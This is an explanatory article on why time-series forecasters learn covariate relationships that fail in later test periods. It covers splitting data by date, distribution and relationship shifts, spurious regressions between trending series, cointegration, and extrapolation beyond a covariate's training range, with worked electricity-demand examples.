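# Why Time-Series Forecasters Learn Covariate Relationships That Fail in the Test Period

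## Covariates, splits by date and the ways data change over time

Time-series forecasting means predicting a quantity's future values from past records. Grid operators forecast electricity demand, for example, and retailers forecast sales. The simplest forecasters use only the quantity's own history. Many also use other series, called covariates, such as the weather, prices or a calendar of promotions. Covariates often make forecasts more accurate. But the relationship a model learns between a covariate and the quantity in its training years can fail in later years, and its forecasts may then be worse than they would have been without the covariate.

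### The forecasting task

Suppose a grid operator wants to forecast a region's electricity demand for each of the next seven days. Demand is the *target*, the series to forecast. The operator also records the temperature, the price of gas and a holiday flag (1 on public holidays, 0 otherwise) each day. These are *covariates*, input series other than the target.

Covariates differ in when their values become known. In *$t_0$*, the technical report for a family of forecasting models, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) separate past covariates, whose values are known only up to the moment of forecasting, from known-future covariates, whose values are also available for the days ahead. The gas price is a past covariate. The holiday flag is a known-future covariate because the calendar is set in advance. Temperature falls between the two, since nobody knows next Tuesday's temperature but the operator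 can give the model a weather forecast instead. Tests can avoid this complication by using the temperature measured later, as Meyer and colleagues did when they forecast hourly electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria. Their reported errors therefore leave out any error that an inaccurate weather forecast would have added.

A model's *lookback window* is the stretch of recent history it reads, and its *horizon* is the number of steps it forecasts. With a lookback of 28 days and a horizon of 7, the operator's model reads four weeks of demand, temperatures, flags and gas prices, plus the flags and forecast temperatures for the coming week, and returns a demand forecast for each of those seven days. To train it, the operator slides this pair of windows along the historical record and adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs come close to the demand that followed. The Victoria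 models are *time-series foundation models*, a newer kind that developers pretrain on a large collection of series and users apply to new series without further training. Such a model has to infer how temperature and demand are related in Victoria largely from the lookback window.

*Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (Zhao, Liu and Prakash, 2025) reports two common measures of forecast error. If y is the actual value and ŷ the forecast, mean absolute error is the average of |y − ŷ| and mean squared error is the average of (y − ŷ)². A forecast that misses by 100 megawatts on one day and 300 on the next has a mean absolute error of 200 megawatts and a mean squared error of 50,000, nine-tenths of which comes from the second day. So a covariate that slightly improves the forecast on most days but makes it much worse on a few can look good by mean absolute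 error and bad by mean squared error.

The natural baseline for judging a covariate is the *covariate-free model*, the same forecaster trained only on the target's own history. A covariate has harmed the forecasts if the model that uses it makes larger errors than the covariate-free model on the same days.

### Why forecasters split their data by date

A model's errors on its training data are a poor guide to its future errors, so forecasters hold some data back. In much of machine learning, people choose the held-back examples at random, but forecasters usually split the data by date. They fit the model on a *training period*, choose its settings on a later *validation period*, and measure the final error on a *test period* that comes after both.

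A random split of the demand data makes the test easier than the operator's real task. If 14 July is in the test set and 13 and 15 July are in the training set, the model only has to fill a one-day gap between two days it has already fitted, with much the same weather and almost the same gas price. The operator has to forecast 14 July without data from 15 July. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for finding such leaks, gives the general rule that an evaluation is meaningful only when the split matches the prediction task.

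How much a random split inflates a model's score depends on the data. *Aeolus* (2025) presents a large dataset of flight delays and scores models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen delayed flight above a randomly chosen punctual one (0.5 is chance). Random splits raised AUC by 0.057 on average. A simple neural network's AUC rose from 0.600 to 0.645, increasing its margin over chance by nearly half.

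Part of such a gap can arise because a model tested in date order often trains on less data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 datasets, adds a control that shuffles the rows but keeps the training sets the same size, and counts only the remaining gap as the effect of time. On currency data the random and date-ordered scores agreed, as expected in a market where past data is of little use for predicting the future. The gap was substantial where the data drifted, for instance where fraudsters changed their methods or sensors degraded.

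Random splits can be appropriate in some cases. In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira and colleagues (2019) compared ways of estimating a forecaster's error on 62 real series. Ordinary cross-validation with random folds gave the best estimates on the 31 stationary series, whose statistical properties stay the same over time. On the other 31, it was among the worst methods, and holding out later data worked best. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage and colleagues (2022) also accept random folds for purely autoregressive models, as long as the model fits the data well. These models use only the target's own past, so the exception doesn't cover a model that takes gas prices as an input.

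With a single split by date, the result depends on whatever happened in one test period. The usual solution is a rolling origin, in which the forecaster issues a forecast, moves the cutoff forward, and repeats. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, describes this as an extension of the single split. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, 46 of them with covariates, uses up to 20 such cutoffs for its smaller datasets, and every test window still comes after the data available to the model.

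When data are split by date, whatever changed between the earlier and later years becomes a difference between the training and test sets. People sometimes mistake this for a defect in the test. A random split would have spread the change over both sets, where it would have done little visible damage. The change can be large. In Victoria, a forecast that repeats the demand of 24 hours earlier missed by an average of 331 megawatts in the last two months of 2014 and by 615 megawatts over the same weeks of 2024, according to Meyer and colleagues. That forecast has no parameters and no covariates, so demand itself had become harder to predict from the day before. A rise in error between two periods is therefore weak evidence against a covariate, and the model that uses it should instead be compared with the covariate-free model on the same days.

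### Changes in the inputs and changes in the relationship

Let X stand for everything the model reads, including past demand as well as the covariates, and let Y stand for demand over the horizon. Probability theory lets one write their joint distribution as a product:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X)

P(X) describes how often each kind of input occurs, such as freezing days or high gas prices. P(Y | X) describes what demand to expect for given inputs. A *distribution shift* is any difference in P(X, Y) between the training period and the test period, and it can come from either factor or both.

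The most drastic change in P(X) is a *range shift*, in which a covariate takes values in the test period that are outside its range in training. If gas cost between 15 and 40 euros throughout the training years and then reaches 120, the model has no data on demand at that price. *CovNovBench* (Pan, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact definition for covariates that record an action, such as a price or a medical dose, by checking whether future values stay between the minimum and maximum of the covariate's history. With past doses of 1 and 3, a future dose of 2 is within range and a dose of 4 is outside it. For covariates that record categories, it checks whether a category is new. By the same logic, if a foundation model is given four weeks without a holiday and has to forecast Christmas Day, the holiday flag takes a new value, even if the full record contains many holidays.

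In milder changes in P(X), each covariate stays within its training range. A test winter may have more freezing days than the training winters did, which matters if the model fits freezing days badly. Or the combination of values may be new, such as very cheap gas on a very cold day. The test in Pan and colleagues checks one covariate at a time, so it would not flag that combination, although the training data contain no more examples of it than of gas at 120 euros. The target's own history can drift too. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* that electricity consumption and road traffic often grow over the years, so the lookback windows of the test period sit at a higher level. Instance normalisation, which rescales each input window by its own mean and standard deviation, mainly addresses this last kind of change.

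A *relationship shift* is a change in P(Y | X). If many households replace gas boilers with electric heat pumps, a day at freezing point brings more electricity demand than it used to, even if the weather hasn't changed. The same inputs then call for a different forecast. Berthelier and colleagues show a real case in which a single electricity customer's consumption was quite different after similar lookback windows.

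Whether a change counts as a relationship shift depends on what is in X. Write u for the share of homes with heat pumps, which the operator does not record. Then

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, u) P(u | X), summed over the possible values of u.

The way demand responds to temperature at any given u may stay the same while u grows. Because u is missing from the inputs, its growth appears as a change in P(Y | X). If the operator had recorded u, the same growth would have been a change in P(X), and quite possibly a range shift.

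Faulty measurement similarly makes it hard to separate a change in P(X) from a change in P(Y | X). *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists sensor replacement and recalibration among the typical causes of a change in P(X) alone, but it seems they can change P(Y | X) too. If a new thermometer reads two degrees high, a reading of 10 now means a true temperature of 8, so the demand that goes with a reading of 10 has also changed.

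Papers use the terms for these changes inconsistently, and "concept drift" is the least consistent. Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, use it for any change in the joint distribution, so a jump in the gas price would qualify. *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for detecting drift, limits the term to a change in P(Y | X), whether or not P(X) also changes. Zhao and colleagues narrow it further, to a change in the conditional distribution while the marginal distributions stay the same. They call the reverse case "temporal shift", but Berthelier and colleagues use that phrase for any difference in P(X) between training and test dates.

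"Covariate shift" also has more than one definition. Webb and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, trace one to a 2012 paper by Moreno-Torres and others. That definition requires both that P(Y | X) stay fixed and that the covariates cause the target. Webb and colleagues prefer "covariate drift", which they use for any change in P(X). The 2012 paper was meant to settle the vocabulary, but Bayram and colleagues (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, observe that more terms have appeared since. In what follows, "relationship shift" means a change in P(Y | X), whether or not P(X) also changes, and "range shift" means test values outside the training range. The older names appear only where an author's wording matters.

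### Three meanings of "spurious"

When a covariate fails in the test period, people tend to call its relationship to the target spurious. The word covers at least three situations, which call for different responses.

A covariate can correlate with the target by coincidence. *Correlation is not Causation*, a set of lecture notes from Queens College in New York, gives the example of two dice rolled five times each. In one instance, the rolls of one die accounted for 67% of the variance in the other. More rolls make such a coincidence less likely, but in time series even thousands of daily records don't rule it out. If gas prices and electricity demand both rose slowly for five years for unrelated reasons, the two series will correlate strongly, and the 1,800 daily observations amount to little more than one observation of two things rising.

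A shared cause can also link a covariate to the target. In a textbook section called *Correlation, causation and forecasting*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos describe a model that predicts drownings at a beach resort from ice-cream sales. Its forecasts can be reasonable even though ice-cream sales don't cause drownings, because hot days bring both more customers and more swimmers. Cold weather may link gas prices and electricity demand in the same way, since it pushes up both. A covariate can therefore be useful without causing the target, and Pan and colleagues state that the word "covariate" implies no causal role.

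A useful covariate needs a lasting relationship with the target. Thomas Lumley argues in *Do predictive models need to be causal?* (2026) that a model predicts well only if its coefficients are about the same in use as they were in the training data. Training on a random sample of the cases where the model will be used can guarantee that. Forecasters cannot sample the future, so they have to rely on the reason for the relationship persisting. This weekend's hangovers predict next weekend's drinking because heavy drinkers have both, which is a fairly durable reason. Cold weather links gas prices to demand, but this link is more fragile because other things move gas prices too.

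In the remaining case, the effect is real, but the model has learned it in the wrong form. Suppose the training years had cool summers. Demand fell steadily as the days got warmer, and the model fitted a straight line. Then a heatwave arrives, air conditioners come on, and demand rises, but the model predicts that it will fall. It would be better to fit a curve or include some hot days in the training data than to remove temperature from the inputs, because temperature does drive demand.

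As a working test, Zhao and colleagues treat a pattern as probably spurious if its correlation with the target appears only sporadically or locally in time. This catches some coincidences, but it can't catch a link that held throughout the training period and ended afterwards. For forecasting, a *spurious relationship* is therefore better defined as a statistical link between covariate and target that holds in the training period and does not persist when conditions change. A misfitted heatwave response is a different fault, though it can produce equally bad forecasts.

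### How a false relationship gets into the model

The model learned the false relationship during training, before the shift. The operator fixes the model's parameters at the end of training, so later changes in gas prices cannot alter them.

The model learned the temporary relationship because nothing in the training data distinguished it from a lasting one. Suppose that throughout the training period each degree of cold added 100 megawatts of demand and 2 euros to the gas price. A model that adds 100 megawatts per degree then gives the same forecasts as one that adds 50 megawatts per euro, or as any blend of the two. All of these models have the same training error, and they have the same validation error if the pattern continues through the validation period. Which blend the operator gets depends on details of the fitting procedure.

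A pipeline then closes in mild weather, and the gas price rises by 30 euros. The temperature rule is unaffected, but the price rule overestimates demand by 1,500 megawatts, and an even blend of the two overestimates it by 750. If the pipeline had stayed open, all three would have kept forecasting equally well, and the operator could not have known which one was running. One such price spike in the training period would have distinguished them.

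Lumley gives the example of a well-known benchmark dataset that describes North American mushrooms from two genera. Models trained on it predict edibility very well from features such as gill colour. Given mushrooms from other genera, such a model would apply the rule about gill colour it had already learned and classify some death caps as edible.

The heat-pump case fits the same account, even though the relationship was genuine while it lasted. Records from the years of gas boilers contain the right response to cold for those years, but no sign that it is about to change. The method in *Adaptive Sampling for Probabilistic Forecasting under Distribution Shift* (Masserano, Rangapuram and colleagues, 2023), which trains on the parts of the history that most resemble the present, has the same limit. It can adapt to a shift that has already begun or one that has happened before. Masserano and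 colleagues write that if the shift occurs only after the forecast starts, the model has to wait until part of it has entered the training data.

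## How a changed relationship turns a useful covariate into a harmful one

A covariate's relationship with the target can change a good deal before the covariate does harm, because a model that uses the outdated relationship may still forecast better than one that ignores the covariate. For a linear model, a few lines of algebra show when the covariate stops improving the forecast.

### The break-even point

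Suppose demand depends on a covariate x through

y = b·x + noise

where y is demand measured as a deviation from its average, and x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The noise has a mean of 0 and a variance of σ², and it is independent of x. The model may have other inputs, such as past demand, but x is independent of those too, so for now one can ignore them. The coefficient b equals b_tr in the training period and b_te in the test period.

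Given plenty of training data, a linear model learns b_tr and forecasts b_tr·x. Its error in the test period is

y − b_tr·x = (b_te − b_tr)·x + noise

The mean squared error is the average of this error squared. The cross term averages to 0 because the noise is independent of x, and x² averages to 1, which leaves (b_tr − b_te)² + σ². The covariate-free model doesn't have x, so its best forecast is the average, which is 0. Its error is b_te·x + noise, and its mean squared error is b_te² + σ².

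The noise costs both models the same, so only the excess errors matter: (b_tr − b_te)² with the covariate and b_te² without it. The difference between them is

(b_tr − b_te)² − b_te² = b_tr·(b_tr − 2·b_te)

If b_tr is positive, this is positive whenever b_te is less than half of b_tr, and the covariate then makes the forecasts worse. A negative b_tr gives the mirror image. With b_tr = 0.8 and a noise variance of 1, the mean squared errors are:

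| Coefficient in the test period | With the covariate | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.16 | 2.44 |
| 0.8 (unchanged) | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| −0.3 | 2.21 | 1.09 |

In the first row, the relationship shifts but the covariate still helps. When heat pumps make demand more sensitive to cold, the model with temperature forecasts less accurately than before, but the model without temperature gets worse much faster. The model with the covariate has an error of 1.16 in both the first and third rows, so the operator can't use that number alone to decide whether to keep the covariate.

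The covariate lowers the error by 0.64 while the relationship holds and raises it by the same amount once the relationship has vanished. Both amounts equal b_tr² for any b_tr, so the covariates that help most in training also raise the error most if their relationship disappears.

The difference between the two models' excess errors is linear in b_te, so over a long test period it depends on b_te only through its average, as long as the variance of x is steady. If the coefficient falls steadily from 0.8 to 0 over two years, its average is 0.4 and the two models tie. The covariate helps in the first year and hurts in the second, but a single score for the whole period would hide both effects. Wider swings in x multiply both excess errors by the same factor, so in this linear case they increase the harm without moving the break-even point.

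### Correlated inputs and limited data

Covariates are rarely independent of each other. Let a second covariate z, also with unit variance, have a correlation of ρ with x and a steady effect of its own. A model trained without x will then give z some of the credit for what x does, by adding ρ·b_tr to the coefficient of z. Working through the same algebra, the difference between the two errors becomes

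(1 − ρ²)·b_tr·(b_tr − 2·b_te)

The break-even point is still half of b_tr, but including x now matters less. With ρ = 0.9 and the numbers from the table, the gain if x keeps its effect and the loss if x loses it entirely are both about 0.12 instead of 0.64. In the second case, the model with x has an error of 1.64 and the model without it has an error of 1.52. Removing x hardly helps because the model still carries most of x's old effect through z.

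That result assumes that ρ stays the same. If x keeps its effect of 0.8 but its correlation with z drops to 0 in the test period, the model with x still has an error of 1.00, while the model without x has an error of 2.16 because it used z as a proxy for x. With this drop in correlation, including x reduces the error unless its coefficient falls below about a tenth of its training value.

Estimation error raises the break-even coefficient. With n independent training observations, the learned coefficient varies randomly around b_tr with a variance of about σ²/n, which adds about the same amount to the error of the model with the covariate. With 50 observations, this adds 0.02, which for a strong covariate raises the break-even coefficient only from 0.40 to about 0.41. But a covariate with a true coefficient of 0.1 can lower the error by only 0.01, so with 50 observations it does harm on average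 even if the relationship stays the same.

*Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024) derives the general version for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. In its formula, a change in the coefficients affects only the part of the error that comes from learning the wrong relationship. This adds to the part that comes from noise in the training sample, which stays the same.

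They also found the break-even point for a group of covariates. If the covariates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the group as a whole does harm when the sum of the products of each covariate's training and test coefficients is less than half the sum of the squared training coefficients. With one covariate, this condition reduces to b_te/b_tr being below one half. The threshold doesn't depend on how noisy the data are.

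### When the effect itself weakens or reverses

A coefficient changes most directly when the covariate's effect changes. Suppose each degree of cold added 100 megawatts of demand in the training years, and a subsidy then led many households to insulate their homes. If a degree of cold now adds 60 megawatts, the old model still forecasts better than a model without temperature. If it adds only 40, the old model forecasts worse, even though temperature still affects demand and the operator might be reluctant to drop it.

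A covariate's effect usually weakens before it reverses. In a region with electric heating and no air conditioning, warm days lower demand. As people install air conditioners, this effect shrinks, reaches zero and may eventually change sign. A model trained in the early years becomes worse than the same model without temperature once the effect has halved, well before the sign changes.

When there are several covariates, effects that reverse do more damage than effects that disappear. By the ratio from Nguyen and colleagues, a group of 20 uncorrelated covariates with equally strong effects becomes harmful once more than 10 of the effects disappear. If the effects reverse instead, six are enough, because five reversals lower the ratio to exactly one half.

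### When a shared cause stops linking the two series

The gas price is useful to the operator mainly because it shares a cause, cold weather, with demand. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, work through a small example of such a covariate, which they call a proxy. The target Y has two causes, C₁ and C₂, and the forecaster records only C₂. There is also a covariate X that has no effect on Y but reflects both causes:

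Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + other noise

The two causes and the two noise terms are all independent with a variance of 1.

A model that uses only C₂ can't predict C₁ or the noise, so its mean squared error is 2. A model that also has X can add C₂ to X to get C₁ plus some noise. C₁ and the noise in this sum have equal variance, so the best estimate of C₁ is half the sum. Using that estimate lowers the error by a quarter, to 1.5, even though X doesn't cause anything.

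A disturbance can affect X alone, as when a pipeline closure moves the gas price for reasons unrelated to the weather. If it adds noise with variance d to X, the model still uses a coefficient of 1/2, and its error rises to 1.5 + d/4. The error of the model without X stays at 2, so the two models are equally accurate when d = 2. The best coefficient for X is 1/(2 + d), which falls from 1/2 at d = 0 to 1/4 at d = 2, as the half rule predicts.

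A disturbance to the hidden cause, C₁, has the opposite effect. If C₁ rises by 2, as in an exceptional cold spell, X rises with it and the model makes up half of the difference. Its error rises from 1.5 to 2.5, compared with a rise from 2 to 6 without X. So X is most valuable in some unusual periods and harmful in others, and knowing that conditions are unusual isn't enough to decide whether to use it.

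Zuo and Wang simulated both kinds of disturbance, along with noise added to C₂. They fitted the models on pooled data from 20 training environments for each kind and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. Including X lowered the error under every shift in C₁ and C₂, but the model without X did better once the noise in X was strong enough. Because the training data contained some noisy versions of X, the models gave X less weight than in the calculation above, and it took more noise for the model without X to do better.

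The relationship between X and Y can also change because Y responds differently to C₁. Suppose the effect of C₁ on Y falls from 1 to 0.5, perhaps because homes that used electric heaters have switched to district heating. The best coefficient for X halves, and the two models have the same error, 1.25. An operator who monitored only the covariates could detect extra noise in X from its increased variance, but would have no warning of this change, because X and C₂ behave as before.

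Zuo and Wang expect the same problem in healthcare, where laboratory measurements are proxies for a patient's underlying condition and a change in measurement practice can weaken the relationship between the two. One response is to use only covariates that cause the target, as some methods for finding stable relationships do. In the numerical example, this would raise the error from 1.5 to 2 for as long as the proxy was reliable.

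### When two series merely trend together

In the remaining case, the covariate and the target were never related. *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) compares the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate, for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. For 46 independent observations of unrelated quantities, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.15, so 0.95 is more than six standard errors from zero and, by the usual test, the odds against getting it by chance were many millions to one.

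Yule thought the correlation was a fluke that would disappear over a long enough period, though he jokingly suggested the progress of science as a shared cause. If it was a fluke, the usual test was badly wrong. The test assumes that each year's value is independent of the last, but the marriage share fell almost without a break for decades, so the 46 years contained far less information than 46 independent observations would.

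Yule showed this with two sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero. Over a short stretch, each wave is nearly a straight line going up or down, so the correlation is close to +1 or −1 almost everywhere, and a short sample is least likely to give the true value of zero.

Yule then made artificial series by drawing cards from a shuffled pack, and later numbered counters from a bag. He computed 600 correlations between unrelated series for each of three kinds of series, using samples of ten values. When the values were independent draws, only 4 of the 600 correlations were stronger than 0.8 in either direction. When each value was the running total of the draws so far, now known as a *random walk*, 71 were. When the series were smoother, so that a rise tended to follow a rise, 349 were, or 58%.

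Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, tested what happens when economists run regressions on series like these. They generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. For each regression they computed the size of the t-statistic, the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. Researchers conventionally treat a value above about 2 as evidence of a relationship. Unrelated series should exceed that threshold in 5% of cases, but these did in about three-quarters. The average was 4.5, compared with the 0.8 that theory predicts for independent observations, and Granger and Newbold estimated that a proper threshold would have been 11.2.

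Adding more irrelevant covariates made the problem worse. With five independent random walks as covariates, the standard test indicated a relationship in 96% of the simulations. The average R² (the share of the target's variance that the regression accounts for) was 0.59 after correction for the number of covariates. A forecaster who saw an R² that high in training would probably keep all five covariates.

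Both statistics mislead because random walks drift. Each shock to a random walk is permanent, so the walk spends long stretches above or below its starting point. Over any given window, two such walks will usually have drifted in the same direction or in opposite directions, and a straight line relating them will fit fairly well, which raises R². The t-statistic is calculated as if the 50 points around that line were independent, but the errors also drift, and neighbouring points are nearly copies of each other. Granger and Newbold recommended checking for this with the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is near 2 when successive errors are unrelated and near 0 when they are almost the same. It averaged 0.32 in their regressions with one covariate.

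A longer record doesn't help. Phillips (1986), in *Understanding spurious regressions in econometrics*, proved that for such series the t-statistic has no limiting distribution and grows without bound as the sample gets longer, so a relationship that doesn't exist looks increasingly significant. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, notes that the correlations don't seem to settle on a single value either, even when the series are independent.

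In *Spurious regressions with stationary series*, Granger, Hyung and Jeon found similar results for independent series that, unlike true random walks, return to their average, but slowly. This held whatever the sample size. Granger and Newbold had already given an example in which two unrelated series each keep 90% of their deviation from average from one step to the next, and the expected R² over 20 observations is 0.47.

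The training coefficient in the break-even formula is, in these cases, a product of chance in the training window. For independent random walks, the slope in the test window is a new chance value, as likely to be negative as positive. Its average is zero, so on average the covariate adds about as much error in the test window as it appeared to remove in training. Using recent demand as an input gives a model some protection, because yesterday's level already accounts for most of today's and leaves less of the drift for the covariate to explain. Granger and Newbold thought that adding past values of the target would reduce the problem but probably not remove it.

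Phillips also argues, in *Spurious Regression Unmasked*, that a regression between independent trending series can validly represent the data. That may be true for describing past data, but a forecaster needs the relationship to continue, and independence gives no reason to expect that.

### Differencing and cointegration

The standard remedy is *differencing*, which replaces each value with its change since the previous one. The changes in a random walk are independent shocks, so the usual statistics work again. When Granger and Newbold repeated their regressions on changes, the test found a relationship in 8% of cases with one covariate, and the average R² was 0.004. They also cite a regression of British consumption on the money stock and other spending between 1947 and 1962, which had a corrected R² of 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes.

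They didn't think differencing would always solve the problem. For series made of a random walk plus some noise, the test on changes still found false relationships about twice as often as it should. They suggested building the model in both levels and changes and comparing the results.

Differencing can also throw away a real relationship. For example, a pipeline might join two gas hubs. The price at each hub wanders like a random walk, but traders ship gas whenever the gap between the prices gets too large, so the second price stays about 2 euros above the first. Statisticians call such series *cointegrated*, meaning that each one wanders but some fixed combination of them, here the gap, keeps returning to its average.

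Now suppose the gap has widened to 6 euros and neither price moved yesterday. A model in levels can predict that the gap will probably shrink by about 4 euros. A model given only yesterday's changes gets two zeros as input, so it can't predict this. For cointegrated series, a regression in levels captures a lasting relationship that differencing removes.

The usual check is the Engle-Granger test, which regresses one series on the other and tests whether the errors keep returning to their average. Unrelated random walks fail because their errors drift too. The test result applies only to the period tested. If the pipeline later closes, the gap between the two series can drift, and the old coefficient can make forecasts worse.

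### The same distinction in a neural forecaster

*TimeBridge* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a neural forecaster built around the difference between spurious and cointegrated series. The model reads 720 past steps of many series at once and cuts each series into short segments. It uses attention, which computes how much weight each piece of the input should have in processing another. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary attention has its own version of spurious regression. Ordinary attention computes the weights by multiplying segments together, so two segments that both lie far above zero get a large weight even if their shapes have nothing in common.

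TimeBridge therefore works in two stages. The first learns short-term patterns within each series separately, and removes the segments' levels by subtracting a moving average before computing the weights. The second merges segments into longer ones and learns relationships between different series, keeping their levels. If the theory is right, removing levels should help in the first stage and hurt in the second, and links between series should be useful only in the second.

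Liu and colleagues tested this by changing one choice at a time. The table gives mean squared errors, averaged over four horizons, for the two datasets with the most series, which cover 862 road sensors in California and 321 electricity customers.

| Version | Traffic | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.360 | 0.149 |
| Levels kept in both stages | 0.371 | 0.153 |
| Levels removed in both stages | 0.374 | 0.153 |
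| Levels kept in the first stage, removed in the second | 0.381 | 0.155 |
| No links between series in either stage | 0.387 | 0.157 |
| Links between series in both stages | 0.376 | 0.156 |
| Links between series in the first stage only | 0.387 | 0.160 |

All the differences are in the predicted direction. Letting the model link series at the second stage lowered the traffic error by 7%, and adding such links at the first stage as well erased more than half of that gain. On the other two datasets, 21 weather measurements and 137 solar plants, these choices made almost no difference. On the weather data, the version without any links between series had a slightly lower error, 0.218 against 0.219.

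Most of these gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs. Over three runs, the full design's error had a standard deviation of 0.008 on traffic and 0.011 on electricity. The 0.027 gain from linking the traffic sensors is well above that variation, but the 0.011 gain from treating levels differently in the two stages is not, nor is any gap in the electricity column.

There is also some doubt that spurious regression and cointegration are the right explanation. Liu and colleagues report a statistic that averages −1.53 for simulated random walks and is more negative for series that return more reliably to their average. It is −15.02 for the traffic data and −37.23 for the solar data, so these series hardly wander. They found 354,627 cointegrated pairs in the traffic data, about 96% of all possible pairs, but this count is hard to interpret because the Engle–Granger test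 assumes that both series wander. If both return to their averages, the errors of almost any regression between them will too. One traffic sensor may help forecast another simply because they sit on connected roads.

The ablations are reasonable evidence that links between many related series can help, and that it matters where a model is allowed to use them. Liu and colleagues left out the second stage for the smallest datasets, which have seven series each.

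### Why more data and more flexible models don't solve it

A temporary relationship can still mislead a forecaster that has a better model or more data from the same period. More data makes the learned coefficient more accurate, but that coefficient converges to b_tr. If b_tr is 0.8 and b_te is 0, a perfect estimate of b_tr gives an error of 1.64, while ignoring the covariate gives 1.00.

Nguyen and colleagues showed that more training data can even increase the test error. With no data, ridge regression sets every coefficient to zero, which is the same as leaving the covariates out. As data accumulate, the coefficients grow towards their training values. If the penalty is the best one for the training distribution and the covariates are uncorrelated with equal variance, the test error moves steadily from its value without the covariates to its value with the training coefficients. On average,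 each additional observation therefore reduces the test error above the break-even point, increases it below that point, and leaves it unchanged exactly at that point.

When some covariates vary much more than others, test error can fall and then rise as the training set grows. A model needs more data to learn the effects of covariates that vary little. If those effects change in the test period, the model first improves as it learns the lasting relationships, then gets worse as it learns the temporary ones. A forecaster who tried only a small and a medium-sized training set might reasonably but wrongly conclude that a large one would be better still.

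Sampling the same years more often helps even less. If gas prices and demand just happened to drift together, hourly data contain the same single drift as daily data.

Flexible models have a similar limit. Minimising squared error fits any model to the average value of the target for each combination of inputs during the training period. A neural network can approximate this average more closely than a straight line can. That helps if the line had the wrong shape, as in a heatwave that the training data partly cover. But if the average has since changed, the network fits the old one more closely. It can also learn temporary patterns that a linear model would miss, such as a link between gas prices and demand that held only on winter weekends.

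Validation doesn't catch this if the validation period follows the old relationship. It is more reliable when only the inputs change. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2022) proves that, in this case, a large ridge-regularised linear model's squared error on the new inputs is a linear function of its squared error on the old ones. Tuning the model on the old inputs therefore also tunes it for the new ones. Once the coefficients change, a lower validation error can go with a higher test error, as the table of worked numbers shows.

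A flexible model can learn from data in which the relationship varies. If the training years include several pipeline closures and the operator records when they happened, a network can learn to give gas prices less weight during a closure. A linear model with a single coefficient for the gas price cannot, however many closures the training data contain. If the training years include no closures, the network cannot learn this either.

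Time-series foundation models work out the relationship from the lookback window each time they make a forecast, but they can still rely on an old relationship if the window is out of date. Nguyen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most such models, to solve linear regression problems from examples in their input. More examples improved the answer when the relationship changed only slightly between the examples and the question, but made it worse when the relationship changed a lot. For the operator, a longer lookback helps until it reaches past the change, after which the added data reflect the old coefficient.

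## What happens when a covariate leaves its training range

A covariate can mislead a forecaster even if its relationship with the target never changes. Suppose that temperature T adds

D = (T − 18)²/10

to electricity demand, in hundreds of megawatts. D is zero at 18 degrees and grows on either side, as people turn on heaters or air conditioners. If the training period covers only 0 to 10 degrees, D falls from 32.4 to 6.4 over that range, and a line through the two end points slopes down by 2.6 per degree. At 28 degrees, the line gives about −40. The true value is 10.

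P(Y | X) is the same in both periods, and only the range of temperatures has shifted. But around 28 degrees the curve rises by 2 per degree, so the linear model fails much as it would if the coefficient had changed sign. A model without temperature could forecast the training average, about 18, and miss by only 8.

Real demand has roughly this shape. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) fits a two-part parabola to hourly demand and temperature in Texas, and *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (Triebe et al., 2025) describes a V-shaped average relationship whose turning point depends on the hour of the day. Several full years of data will usually include both sides of the curve, but a few months of data or the lookback window of a foundation model may not.

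### How different models continue beyond their data

Good models give similar forecasts within the training range because the same data constrain them all, but beyond it the forecast depends largely on the type of model. The table continues the example with a neural network that fits the curve perfectly up to 10 degrees and then carries on in a straight line, and a decision tree whose warmest group of training days runs from 9 to 10 degrees.

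| | At 28 degrees | At 38 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 40 |
| Line through the end points | −40 | −66 |
| Neural network | −22 | −38 |
| Decision tree | 7 | 7 |
| Training average, without temperature | 18 | 18 |

The tree does best at 28 degrees, but only because the curve happens to have come back up to about the right height.

A decision tree uses a series of thresholds to sort the training days into groups, called leaves, and forecasts the average demand of the leaf a new day falls into. All its thresholds lie between values in the training data, so a day at 28 degrees lands in the same leaf as a day at 10. Once a covariate passes its training maximum, raising it further doesn't change the forecast. Scikit-learn's documentation page *Decision Trees* warns that trees extrapolate poorly for this reason. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) gives three situations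 in which this matters for solar power: the owner extends the plant, the panels degrade, or the weather is unlike any in the training data.

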